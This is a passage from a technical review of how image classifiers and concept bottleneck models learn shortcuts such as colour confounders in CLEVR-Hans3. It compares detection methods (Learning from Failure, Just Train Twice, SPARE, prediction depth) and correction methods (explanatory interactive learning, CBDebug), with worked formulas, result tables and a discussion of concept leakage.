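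The two cases also looked different during training. When colour was the confounder, the loss on images with the usual colour soon fell to almost zero, while the loss on counterexamples rose before it began to fall. When the digit was the confounder, the two loss curves were nearly indistinguishable.

Learning from Failure uses this difference to train two networks side by side. One of them learns the shortcut on purpose, with the loss

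loss = (1 − P^k) / k

where P is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and k is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, this loss multiplies each example's influence by P^k. If k is 0.7, an example with P = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence and one with P = 0.1 keeps only 20%, so the network concentrates on whatever it already finds easy. The other network gives each example the weight

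weight = L_B / (L_B + L_D)

where L_B is the shortcut network's cross-entropy on that example and L_D is its own. Suppose a zero has the colour of the nines. If the shortcut network gives "zero" a probability of 5% and the other network gives it 50%, the weight is 3.00 / (3.00 + 0.69) ≈ 0.81. For a zero in its usual colour, with probabilities of 99% and 90%, the weight is about 0.09. With 99.5% of the training images confounded, the method raised accuracy on unrelated colours from 35.3% to 63.4%.

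Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do something similar in sequence:

1. Train a network in the usual way for a limited number of epochs.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network on data in which the listed examples appear many times.

This raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA.

The list is a crude detector, though. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images. The list included 87.5% of them, but they made up only 19% of the list. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that roughly another quarter was landbirds on water and about half was waterbirds on water, which the shortcut classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network misclassifies these because waterbirds are the rarer class. A developer reading the list would therefore see errors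 caused by the shortcut mixed with errors caused by class imbalance.

### Clustering after one or two epochs

The method SPARE looks for the groups even earlier. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove that a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. During this phase, the contributions of the two features to the output grow in proportion to

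shortcut: ‖v_s‖² · (n_same − n_other) / n

intended feature: ‖v_c‖² · n_class / n

where ‖v_s‖ and ‖v_c‖ are the sizes of the features, n_same and n_other count the examples with the shortcut feature inside and outside the class, n_class is the size of the class and *n* is the size of the data set.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples in two equal classes, with a shortcut of size 3 that is right 95% of the time and an intended feature of size 1. The shortcut contributes 9 × (4,750 − 250) / 10,000 = 4.05 to the output, and the intended feature contributes 0.5. An ordinary example has an output of 4.05 + 0.5 = 4.55 in the direction of its class, while a counterexample has 0.5 − 4.05 = −3.55. Unless the noise is large, the two groups are easy to separate. SPARE clusters the outputs within each class, then samples the smaller clusters more often for the rest of training.

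Yang and colleagues compared the methods by worst-group accuracy. UrbanCars contains pictures of cars with two confounders, the background and a nearby object.

| Data set | Ordinary training (%) | Learning from Failure (%) | Just Train Twice (%) | SPARE (%) | SPARE clusters at epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, five classes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 83.0 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 78.0 | 83.1 | 91.6 | 2 |
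| CelebA | 47.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 90.3 | 1 |
| UrbanCars | 28.4 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 76.9 | 2 |

Learning from Failure did no better than ordinary training on the coloured digits here, with a worst-group accuracy of zero and an average of 25%. Nam and colleagues obtained 63.4% on another version with the same share of confounded images, so the method's success evidently depends on the details of the set-up.

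### The hidden need for labels

These methods don't use labels for the confounder during training, but their users have to choose settings, such as when to stop training the first network. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with known groups. When they used average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure had similar drops. The labelled set can be small, since 119 validation images were enough to reach 86.9% on Waterbirds, but someone must know the confounder to label them.

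SPARE reduces this problem because it only has to choose between the first few epochs. On the benchmarks, Yang and colleagues still made that choice by comparing the clusters with known groups. They had no group labels for Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, so they looked at the clusters after epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. The network was classifying many frogs as insects, and by epoch 8 the insect images had split into two visibly different groups. Heatmaps showed that the network was relying on green leaves. The method thus helped find an unknown shortcut during training, but people had to look at the images and name what they had in common.

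More basically, all three methods need counterexamples, and the CLEVR-Hans3 training images contain none for a network to misclassify or a clustering algorithm to separate. A few exceptions may not be enough either. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, applied Just Train Twice to a small language model and 10,000 sentences, 99% of which contained a shortcut. The first model misclassified only 7 sentences, so it had apparently fitted nearly all of the roughly 100 without the shortcut, leaving the method almost none for its list of errors.

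### Prediction depth

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) looks for shortcuts without counterexamples, by measuring how early in its layers a network reaches a decision. At each layer, the method compares an image's internal representation with those of training images, and the nearest ones vote on its class. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this vote no longer changes. In a five-layer network, votes of 3, 8, 8, 8 and 8 give a depth of 2, while votes of 3, 8, 3, 8 and 8 give a depth of 4. Early layers tend to learn easy features and settle early in training, so many images with very low depths may indicate a shortcut.

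Murali and colleagues tested this on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters. They added a white patch whose position indicated the class to every training image, so the shortcut had no counterexamples. The mean depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06. The network trained with patches classified about 8% of the original characters correctly, compared with about 98% for one trained without them.

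They also examined a network trained to find pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which is often visible in the image. After one epoch, the distribution of image depths in this 121-layer network already had peaks at 4 and 40, which hardly changed afterwards. Heatmaps at the early layers highlighted chest drains and other irrelevant objects. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not. In all the paper's experiments, the suspicious peak appeared within two epochs, while accuracy and AUC curves showed no sign of the shortcut.

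But a low depth does not prove a shortcut. Ordinary handwritten digits had a mean depth of only 2.2 because they are easy to classify. The pneumothorax peaks were suspicious because radiologists find the task hard, and that knowledge came from outside the network. Heatmaps then identified the drain, but they could not identify the gray color in CLEVR-Hans3. The depth would probably not be unusually low for that data set either, since the shortcut still requires the network to find a large cylinder along with the gray cube.

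### Mutual information

In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) track how much information a network's representation Z keeps about its input X. This quantity, I(X;Z), should be small if the network relies on a simple shortcut. In their main experiment, the network had to tell odd digits from even ones, and every even digit in training had a white patch in the corner. A representation that recorded only whether the patch was present would hold at most one bit of information about the image.

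The information rose at first and then fell sharply, and the loss on clean test images increased after the fall began. Adnan and colleagues conclude that the network passed through better solutions before it learned the shortcut. If so, the order is the opposite of what the other detectors assume, which is that a network learns the shortcut first.

The rising loss is weak evidence for this reading. Take the earlier example with x₁ = y and x₂ = 3y, where the weights are *c* and 3*c* throughout training, so the model never changes its strategy. Suppose it trains with squared error, the loss that Adnan and colleagues' analysis uses, and half of the clean test examples are counterexamples. In the direction of the true class, the score is 10*c* on ordinary examples and −8*c* on counterexamples, so the average test loss is

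½(1 − 10c)² + ½(1 + 8c)²

As training raises *c* from 0 to 0.1, where the model fits every training example exactly, the test loss dips from 1 to 0.99 and then rises to 1.62. A late rise in test loss can therefore come from growing confidence in a shortcut the model has used from the start. Growing confidence doesn't explain the sharp fall in information, which may instead come from a change of strategy.

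The method has practical limits too. The information fell much less when the patch appeared on only some of the even digits. With a natural confounder, hair colour in celebrity portraits, the information settled at a lower level than in a run without the shortcut, but developers who don't suspect a shortcut have no such run to compare with. Adnan and colleagues could compute the information only for idealised networks of infinite width, and it is hard to estimate for the networks used in practice.

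### When the learning order misleads

Apart from mutual-information monitoring, these detectors assume that a network learns the shortcut first. This assumption follows from simplicity bias and seems to hold when the shortcut is much easier than the intended feature. Murali and colleagues tested other cases using stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with the shortcut in the top half and the intended feature in the bottom half. They then blanked out the top half and measured accuracy, for which chance level is 50%.

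| Shortcut (mean depth) | Intended feature (mean depth) | Accuracy without the shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of vehicles (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95 |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75 |
| Photographs of vehicles (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5 |
| Characters with a patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78 |

The networks ignored the vehicles, which were harder to learn than the intended features, but relied on the digits when clothing was the intended feature. With the patched characters, where both halves were easy, the standard deviation over four runs was 20 points. When the two features are about equally hard, the difficulty ranking does not predict which one a given run will use.

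A model can also rely on a shortcut that isn't easier to learn. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that this depends on the data set and the task. With Nagarajan and colleagues' copied images, for example, the model relied on the shortcut because of how often it appeared.

Nam and colleagues point out that networks tend to fit randomly mislabelled examples late, as they do counterexamples to a shortcut. A method that gives more weight to high-loss examples may therefore emphasise labelling errors along with the useful counterexamples. And an easy feature that the network learns in the first epoch may be the intended one rather than a shortcut.

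### A concept monitor for CLEVR-Hans3

Concepts could help name what the network has learned, a problem that heatmaps left unsolved. To monitor the neuro-symbolic model, developers might take the same few hundred class 1 validation images at every checkpoint and use integrated gradients to score each table entry's effect on the class 1 output. They would then divide each score by the total, because the raw scores add up to the change in output and so tend to grow as the model becomes more confident.

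The figures below are invented to illustrate what such a monitor could record.

| Epoch | Cube is gray | Cube has cube shape | Cylinder has cylinder shape | All other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 30% | 14% | 14% | 42% |
| 20 | 33% | 17% | 17% | 33% |

The last row matches the model that requires gray in the earlier worked example. In a model that followed the intended rule, the share of "gray" would fall to zero while "cube" and "cylinder" rose to 25% each. By epoch 5 of the invented run, gray counts for about twice as much as either shape. A person who knows the class rule could notice the problem then without any clean images, stop training, and look for cubes of other colours.

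Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* that detecting shortcuts unavoidably requires human judgment. Their method shows a person the features of a data set that best predict the class. It examines the data and does not follow a classifier through training.

It is unknown whether the monitor would give a useful early warning. The share of "gray" might rise for a few epochs and then fall, or it might become clear no earlier than a clean test set would reveal the problem. The neuro-symbolic model would be a good test case because its reliance on gray varied considerably between runs. If the share of "gray" at epoch 5 predicted which runs would do badly, developers could abandon those runs early. The main tables in the CLEVR-Hans papers report results for finished models, so they don't show whether it does.

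### Probes during training

The closest existing experiment uses language models. Singh fine-tuned two small ones, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on tasks with three shortcuts:

- **Capitalisation:** in a sentiment task, negative sentences are in capitals and positive ones in lower case.
- **Speaker prefix:** in the same task, positive sentences begin with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".
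- **Word overlap:** in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the amount of shared vocabulary indicates the answer.

After every 10% of training, Singh fitted two linear classifiers, called probes, to the model's internal activity at each layer. One predicted the task label and the other predicted the shortcut. Each probe has a list of weights, which defines a direction in the space of activity, and the measure is

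alignment = |cos(w_task, w_shortcut)|

An alignment of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and 1 means they lie along the same line. Singh argues that a model can contain information about a shortcut without using it, and that harm comes when the two directions align.

Llama's accuracy on clean sentences was 49.0% when capitalisation appeared in 99% of the training sentences, compared with 93.2% without the shortcut. Alignment in the deep layers rose early in training and stayed high. Singh reports that, for word overlap, alignment also rose with the gap between shortcut-aligned and clean accuracy. For the speaker prefix, which serves as a negative control, the shortcut probe was almost perfectly accurate but alignment was lower.

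Singh therefore took the measurements during training. The claim that alignment sometimes rises *before* performance suffers is less well supported, because the paper plots the accuracy gap against the share of confounded data, not training time. Showing which changed first would require measuring clean accuracy at the same checkpoints.

The negative control is not very convincing either. For Llama, the speaker prefix produced a gap of 30 points at 99%, twice the gap for word overlap, yet the plotted alignment for both shortcuts lay between about 0.09 and 0.15. A developer could not tell from a value in that range how large the gap was. Singh also penalised alignment during training, and clean accuracy rose by exactly 10.0 points in both models for both capitalisation and word overlap. Such a uniform improvement is surprising and needs replication by others.

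Even if the measure proves reliable, it can only track a shortcut that someone already suspects, because the shortcut probe needs examples labelled for the shortcut. Singh fitted the probes on a balanced set in which half of the examples contained the shortcut. Singh's "concept" is also the task label itself. The experiment does not split the decision into named properties such as "gray" and "cube", so it is at most indirect evidence for a concept monitor.

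Other recent work on concepts starts from finished models. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images, trains a separate classifier at each level, and checks whether attributions to real concepts track the loss of accuracy. This is close to monitoring, but it compares models trained with different amounts of confounding, not checkpoints of one model. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) starts from a trained CBM, in which a person marks the undesired concepts.

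A limited search found no other study that tracks concept use across training, or any that compares training-time detection with and without concepts. The claim that concepts make shortcuts easier to detect *during* training is therefore plausible but untested. Researchers could test it directly on CLEVR-Hans3 by training the neuro-symbolic model several times and recording the share of "gray" and the prediction depth at every checkpoint. They would use clean images only to establish when the gap opened. Judges who had not been told about the gray cube would then each see one of the two records and say when, if ever, they became suspicious and what they suspected.

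## Can a shortcut be removed by correcting the concepts?

A person who notices that a classifier relies on "gray" can try to correct that reliance without collecting clean images. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) is a family of methods for doing this. The model gives a prediction and an explanation for an example, and the person can correct either one. Training then continues on the corrected labels and explanations.

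### The explanation loss

XIL adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_task + λ · Σᵢ r(Aᵢ, eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the model's explanation for example *i*, Aᵢ is the person's correction, *r* measures how far the two disagree, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the full version by Stammer and colleagues, one such term applies to heatmaps and another to concept scores. They use two forms of *r*.

If the person marks what the model *should* use, the penalty is the squared difference

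r = Σ_d (A_d − e_d)²

where A_d is 1 for every relevant entry *d* and 0 for the rest. Take the earlier scene with a large gray cube and a large cylinder, which two models assigned to class 1 with a probability of 95%. If the highest score in each explanation is scaled to 1, the model that requires gray has a score of 1 for "gray" and 0.5 for each of the four entries in the class rule. The correction has 0 for "gray" and 1 for the other four, so the penalty is 1² + 4 × 0.5² = 2. The model that follows the intended rule matches the correction exactly and has a penalty of 0. Both models have the same task loss, about 0.05, so only the penalty favours the intended rule. It does so even though the training data contain no counterexamples.

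If the person marks what the model should *not* use, the penalty is

r = Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂z_d Σ_k log p_k)²

where A_d is now 1 for each forbidden entry, z_d is the entry's value and p_k is the predicted probability of class *k*. The derivative measures how strongly the class probabilities react to a small change in the entry. It can be large even when the entry is 0, so this penalty also works on scenes that contain nothing gray.

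### Correcting heatmaps and correcting concepts

Stammer and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation on CLEVR-Hans. The corrections for the CNN were masks that marked the objects in the class rule, while those for the neuro-symbolic model marked the relevant entries in the table of objects. Both experiments used the squared difference.

| Data set | What was corrected | Test accuracy before (%) | Test accuracy after (%) | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
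|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | CNN's heatmaps | 70.34 | 70.77 | 29.21 | 28.92 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Neuro-symbolic model's concepts | 81.71 | 91.31 | 16.84 | 8.69 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | CNN's heatmaps | 84.50 | 89.26 | 11.59 | 6.82 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Neuro-symbolic model's concepts | 90.97 | 94.96 | 5.91 | 3.80 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, correcting the concepts cut the gap by almost half, while correcting the heatmaps barely reduced it, as one would expect when the confounder and the object share the same pixels.

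On CLEVR-Hans7, heatmap correction raised the CNN's test accuracy by 4.8 points, slightly more than concept correction raised the neuro-symbolic model's. The CNN's validation accuracy stayed at 96.1%, so it had become less dependent on the confounders, not better at the task overall. Stammer and colleagues call the effect of heatmap correction marginal, which is fair for CLEVR-Hans3 but not for CLEVR-Hans7. The CNN depended less strictly on gray in the larger data set, so attending to both objects may have been enough to change more of its decisions. The evidence that concepts are easier to correct than heatmaps comes mainly from CLEVR-Hans3.

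The comparison between the corrected and uncorrected neuro-symbolic models is also flawed, because Stammer and colleagues trained the corrected one with an initial learning rate of 0.001 and the uncorrected one with 0.0001. Some of the 9.6-point improvement could come from this difference. Training the uncorrected model at the higher rate would show whether it does.

The correction did change the explanations as intended. On the clean test images of CLEVR-Hans3, their total difference from the correct explanation fell by 73%, from 4.99 to 1.37. On CLEVR-Hans7 it fell by 54%, but by only 29% in each of the two classes that Stammer and colleagues single out as requiring counting. They suspect that the Set Transformer counts poorly. If so, telling the model which objects matter would not help much, because it would still have difficulty computing the rule.

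Some of the remaining errors seem to come from object recognition mistakes. When the researchers supplied the true table of objects instead of the predicted one, the corrected model's test accuracy was nearly perfect. But with the predicted tables, the same model scored 100% on the confounded validation images. Perhaps it still used the confounder as extra evidence, which would compensate for recognition mistakes only in images that contained the confounder.

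### What the simulated user knew

A program simulated the human user in these experiments and supplied the true class rule for every training image. The corrections therefore contained the complete answer to the task, marking the cube's colour as irrelevant and its size and shape as relevant.

Anyone who can write such corrections could write the rules as a program instead. Shindo and colleagues did this, and their system scored 98.40% on the clean images of CLEVR-Hans3, seven percentage points more than the corrected neuro-symbolic model. The XIL result therefore shows that the loss can transfer a known rule into a network, at least partly, but not whether people would notice the gray cube and correct it accurately.

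### A single rule: "never use gray"

Correcting thousands of explanations one by one would be tedious, so Stammer and colleagues also tried telling the model once, for the whole data set, that gray should never affect the prediction. This correction uses the penalty for forbidden entries. It is much easier for the user, who has to recognise one irrelevant concept but does not have to state the class rules.

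The paper gives the accuracy for class 1 and for all classes together. Every class counts equally in the overall figure, so the average for the other two follows from

(3 × overall accuracy − class 1 accuracy) / 2

| Clean test images | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 52.98 | 83.50 |
| Classes 2 and 3, average (calculated) | 96.08 | 83.14 |
| All classes | 81.71 | 83.26 |

Class 1 improved by 30.5 points, but the other two classes lost about 13 points on average. The overall gain was 1.55 points, which Stammer and colleagues describe as a minor advantage. With five runs per model, this gain is only about half its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

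Classes 2 and 3 declined even though gray plays no part in their rules, possibly because the penalty or the higher learning rate made training less stable. The standard deviation of the overall accuracy rose from 3.09 to 6.46 points, which suggests that some runs went badly.

The correction could also have exposed a reliance on metal that was hidden because the uncorrected model used class 2 as a default. A corrected model with a different default would start to misclassify scenes with a rubber sphere. If accuracy on class 3 stayed near 100%, accuracy on class 2 must have fallen to about 66%. A model that always required metal would score about 50% on class 2, so 66% would fit partial reliance on metal. Accuracy by class and material would show whether this happened.

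The rule also has a loophole. Each object in the table has exactly one of eight colours, so

gray = 1 − (red + blue + green + … )

where the sum covers the other seven colours. In the earlier worked example, the model that requires gray gives that entry a weight of 8. It could instead give "gray" no weight, give each of the other colours a weight of −8, and add 8 to the constant. Its predictions would be the same for every possible scene, and the penalty on "gray" would be zero. This may be one reason why class 1 stopped at 83.50%.

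Forbidding all colours would close the loophole, but class 3 requires a blue sphere and a yellow one. The method can apply a correction to a single class, so a user could forbid all colours for class 1 only. Writing that correction takes more knowledge of the task than writing "never use gray".

### Penalising a concept or deleting it

A user can also delete a concept from the encoding, so that the classifier never receives it. *Neural Concept Binder* compares this with XIL on the simplified, single-object version of CLEVR-Hans3, where the uncorrected classifier scored 79.29% on clean images. In one experiment, the researchers penalised explanations that used the gray concepts, and in the other they set those concepts to zero in every image and retrained the classifier.

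Both corrections improved accuracy on clean images, but deletion worked better. Deletion is also simpler because it doesn't require choosing λ or computing explanations during training. However, the comparison used only one trained model, so the ranking could change with another.

Deleting a concept can also leave the shortcut in place. If a user removes only "gray" from the encoding, gray objects become the only ones without a colour, and a classifier could learn to recognise them by the missing colour. The Neural Concept Binder can also spread gray over several concepts, and in the earlier test it mixed one of these with red. If the user misses a gray concept, the shortcut remains available, but deleting the mixed concept removes some information about red.

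Developers could avoid both problems by giving the large cube in each class 1 table a random colour and keeping the label. This would turn most of those tables into counterexamples without requiring new images.

### A second model in place of the person

Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, replace the human user with another model, the critic. Their method has four steps, and the last three can repeat:

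1. The classifier, or learner, trains on the task in the usual way.
2. It produces explanations for a set of images.
3. The critic tests how useful these explanations are for the same task.
4. The learner trains again on both the task and the critic's feedback.

For CLEVR-Hans3, the explanations are logical statements, such as "class 1 images contain a large cube and a large cylinder". The learner produces several candidate statements for each class. The critic, a program that reasons with such statements, estimates how probable each one is given the images and selects the best. Training then penalizes the learner when its concept scores differ from the selected statement.

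The researchers also tested a version for CNNs, in which the explanation is a heatmap and the critic is another CNN that predicts the class from the heatmap alone. They used coloured digits and DecoyMNIST, where the confounder is a spot in the corner of the image. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, averaged over five runs.

| Data set | Explanation | Clean images available | Ordinary training (%) | With critic (%) |
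|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Concepts | None | 85.96 | 90.90 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Concepts | A subset | 91.23 | 95.64 |
| DecoyMNIST | Heatmap | None | 63.52 | 78.99 |
| DecoyMNIST | Heatmap | A subset | 86.88 | 88.43 |
| Coloured digits | Heatmap | None | 59.34 | 57.62 |
| Coloured digits | Heatmap | A subset | 87.24 | 46.01 |

When clean images are available, only the critic's set contains them, which helps explain the improvement on CLEVR-Hans3. A statement that requires a gray cube would be false for most of the clean class 1 images, so the critic should select a statement that doesn't require gray. The models with ordinary training had the same clean images in their training data, so the gain came from how the method used them.

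The improvement without any clean images is harder to explain, because the statement with "gray" is true of every class 1 image the critic receives. If the critic multiplies the probabilities of the individual conditions, adding "gray" can only lower the result, which would favour the shorter statement. The evidence for this improvement is also weaker, because the 4.9-point difference is less than twice its standard error and the uncorrected model already scored 4 points higher than the similar model in the 2021 experiments.

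For the coloured digits, Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues attribute the failure to the heatmaps, which cannot separate colour from shape. A network that uses only colour can therefore produce a heatmap with a clear outline of a nine, which the critic will recognise. The feedback then rewards the network without discouraging its use of colour. DecoyMNIST avoids this problem because its spot is separate from the digit.

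This explains why accuracy did not improve, but not why it fell by 41 points. Most of the drop probably comes from how the experiment divides the clean images. With ordinary training, the network learned from them directly and reached 87.24%. With the critic, they could influence the network only through heatmaps, which carried no useful information about colour. The clean images therefore contributed almost nothing, and accuracy should have been close to the 57.62% reached without them. It was another 12 points lower, so the feedback itself seems to have done some harm.

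### Removing concepts from a bottleneck model

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), six people reviewed the concepts of CBMs trained on photographs and marked those that seemed irrelevant to the task, such as "forest" in a bird classifier. The researchers then removed the marked concepts.

Removing the irrelevant concepts may not be enough, because the remaining concepts can contain some of the same information. The model may also have underused the relevant concepts while it relied on the irrelevant ones. The paper therefore proposes a three-step retraining method called CBDebug.

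First, it records how strongly each training image activates the marked concepts. Next, it gives every image a weight that makes these activations independent of the class. To find the weights, it makes a copy of the data with shuffled class labels and trains a small classifier to tell the copy from the original. If η is the estimated probability that an example comes from the shuffled copy, its weight is

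u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose landbirds and waterbirds are equally common, and 95% of each appear on their usual background. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the original data and 25% of the shuffled copy, so η is about 0.91 and their weight is 10. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the original data and 25% of the shuffled copy, so their weight is about 0.53. After weighting, both groups contribute equally.

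Finally, CBDebug adds material from a marked concept to images that have low weights. For example, it might blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water and keep the label "waterbird". This can create counterexamples when the confounder is a background. It would not help with CLEVR-Hans3, since adding a gray patch to a scene doesn't change the colour of the cube. Weighting would not help there either, because the training data have no counterexamples to emphasise.

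The researchers tested two kinds of CBM. PIP-Net uses image patches as concepts and learns 100 to 200 of them. Post-hoc CBM uses text descriptions scored by CLIP and has only 10 to 30. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts.

| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds (%) | PIP-Net, MetaShift (%) | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds (%) | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift (%) |
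|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| CBDebug, weighting only | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| CBDebug, complete | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Removing the concepts without retraining helped PIP-Net slightly but made Post-hoc CBM worse. The paper suggests that a model with so few concepts has little left to base its predictions on once its main shortcut is removed.

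Ordinary retraining often brought the shortcut back through other concepts. On Waterbirds, the most important concepts of the original Post-hoc CBM included "lake" and "forest". After these were removed and the model was retrained on the same confounded data, "water" and "bamboo" were among the top concepts. With CBDebug, the top concepts were all features of birds, such as "duck-like body" and "orange eyes".

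CBDebug had the best worst-group accuracy in three of the four cases. The exception was Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, where weighting alone did slightly better, but with standard deviations of about 15 points. Even after correction, that model misclassified nearly half of its worst group.

The researchers also used a language model to choose the concepts to remove. For Post-hoc CBM on CelebA, worst-group accuracy then rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images, the AUC rose from 39.3% to 58.0%, which is still only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

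The part of the experiment with human users is more realistic than simulating a user who knows the true class rules, but the users were instructed to select spurious concepts, so they knew there were some to find. A developer reviewing a new model would not know this.

### Comparing correction methods when data are scarce

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting an image classifier that has already learned a shortcut. The classifiers are ordinary image networks, but two of the methods resemble the concept corrections above. Both begin by finding a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the confounder:

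- P-ClArC removes the part of the activity that lies along this direction, much like deleting a concept.
- RR-ClArC penalises the network for reacting to changes along it, much like XIL.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates images with small changes that reverse the network's decision and uses them to extend the training data.
- Group DRO and deep feature reweighting are the two methods that Kirichenko and colleagues compared on Waterbirds and CelebA.

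The conditions were deliberately hard, because training data were scarce, the confounder accompanied the class in nearly every image, and the validation set had the same problem. Delzer and Bender made two confounded versions of each data set, one with the confounder distributed symmetrically across the classes and one with it distributed asymmetrically.

All the methods except CFKD need labels identifying which images contain the confounder. The researchers therefore ran each of these four methods twice, once with the true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy, a technique that clusters heatmaps to find groups of images a network treats alike.

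The three explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, and CFKD was the most consistent. This fits the earlier evidence on counterexamples, since CFKD adds images that can separate the shortcut from the intended rule. Bender also led the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

SpRAy worked poorly on complex features and very small groups, which limits the methods that depend on its labels. Delzer and Bender also found that the validation sets contained too few counterexamples to choose settings reliably. XIL has the same problem. Stammer and colleagues weighted the concept penalty at 1,000 on CLEVR-Hans3 and 10 on CLEVR-Hans7, and a fully confounded validation set could not have shown which weight removed the shortcut.

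## When does a concept representation hide a shortcut?

Preventing a model from using the concept "gray" only works if the "gray" score measures whether an object is gray. Anyone reading a concept explanation relies on the same assumption. If a concept's score depends on something other than what its name describes, the model can use a shortcut through a concept with a harmless name, and the explanation will look correct.

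### Concept leakage

Many concept models use soft concepts, which are scores between 0 and 1 for how confident the model is that a concept is present. Such a score holds more information than a yes or no. Suppose a network scores the concept "is a 4" as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

where *t* measures how far an image lies on the "4" side of the network's decision boundary. In a collection without any fours, every digit lies on the other side, but some lie closer to the boundary than others. If the odd digits have t = −2 and the even ones t = −4, their scores are 0.12 and 0.02. Both scores mean "not a 4", yet a classifier could identify every odd digit by checking whether the score is above 0.05. Someone who inspected its weights would wrongly conclude that being a 4 is evidence of being odd.

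*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a classifier had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images contained no fours or fives, so the true concept labels were useless, and a classifier that used them should have scored 50%. A classifier that used soft scores for the two concepts reached 69%. These scores partly followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

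Training the concept detectors separately from the classifier does not prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even though they trained the detectors first, without the odd and even labels, and then left them unchanged. Earlier work had attributed leakage to joint training, in which the detectors learn together with the classifier and are directly rewarded for encoding the class.

Another of their experiments shows how leakage could hide a confounder. Each example had three independent numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the label was whether at least two of them were positive. A jointly trained CBM had only two concepts, "x is positive" and "y is positive". These determine the label in half of the cases, and in the other half it depends on the sign of *z*. A classifier that used only the two concepts could therefore be right at most 75% of the time, with an AUC of 0.875. The CBM's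 AUC was 0.999, and its scores for the *x* and *y* concepts each predicted the sign of *z* with an AUC of about 0.75. If *z* had been a confounder such as a source tag, an explanation would have listed only the two legitimate concepts. Adding an unnamed unit to the model didn't reliably move the information about *z* into that unit.

The obvious remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1. In the example with the fours, all the digits would then get 0, which would stop the leak. But the classifier could no longer distinguish a confident detection from a doubtful one. Rounding also doesn't fully stop the leak when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by dividing the space of images at random, and even the rounded labels distinguished odd digits from even ones better as the number of concepts grew.

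Comparing a classifier's accuracy on true concept labels with its accuracy on soft concept scores can still reveal a leak. In one artificial task, the true labels gave 74.5% accuracy and the soft scores gave 95.9%, although the detectors identified only 87.0% of the concepts correctly. The extra accuracy must come from information other than the concepts themselves.

### Correlated concepts

A concept detector is itself a classifier, so it can also learn a shortcut. Suppose a "cube" detector is trained on scenes in which every cube is gray and no other object is. The detector could match all its labels by responding only to gray. A classifier that required "large cube" and "large cylinder" would then appear to follow the intended rule for class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3, while the whole model required a gray object. The classifier's weight on the "gray" concept could be zero, in which case penalising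 or deleting that concept would not change the model's predictions.

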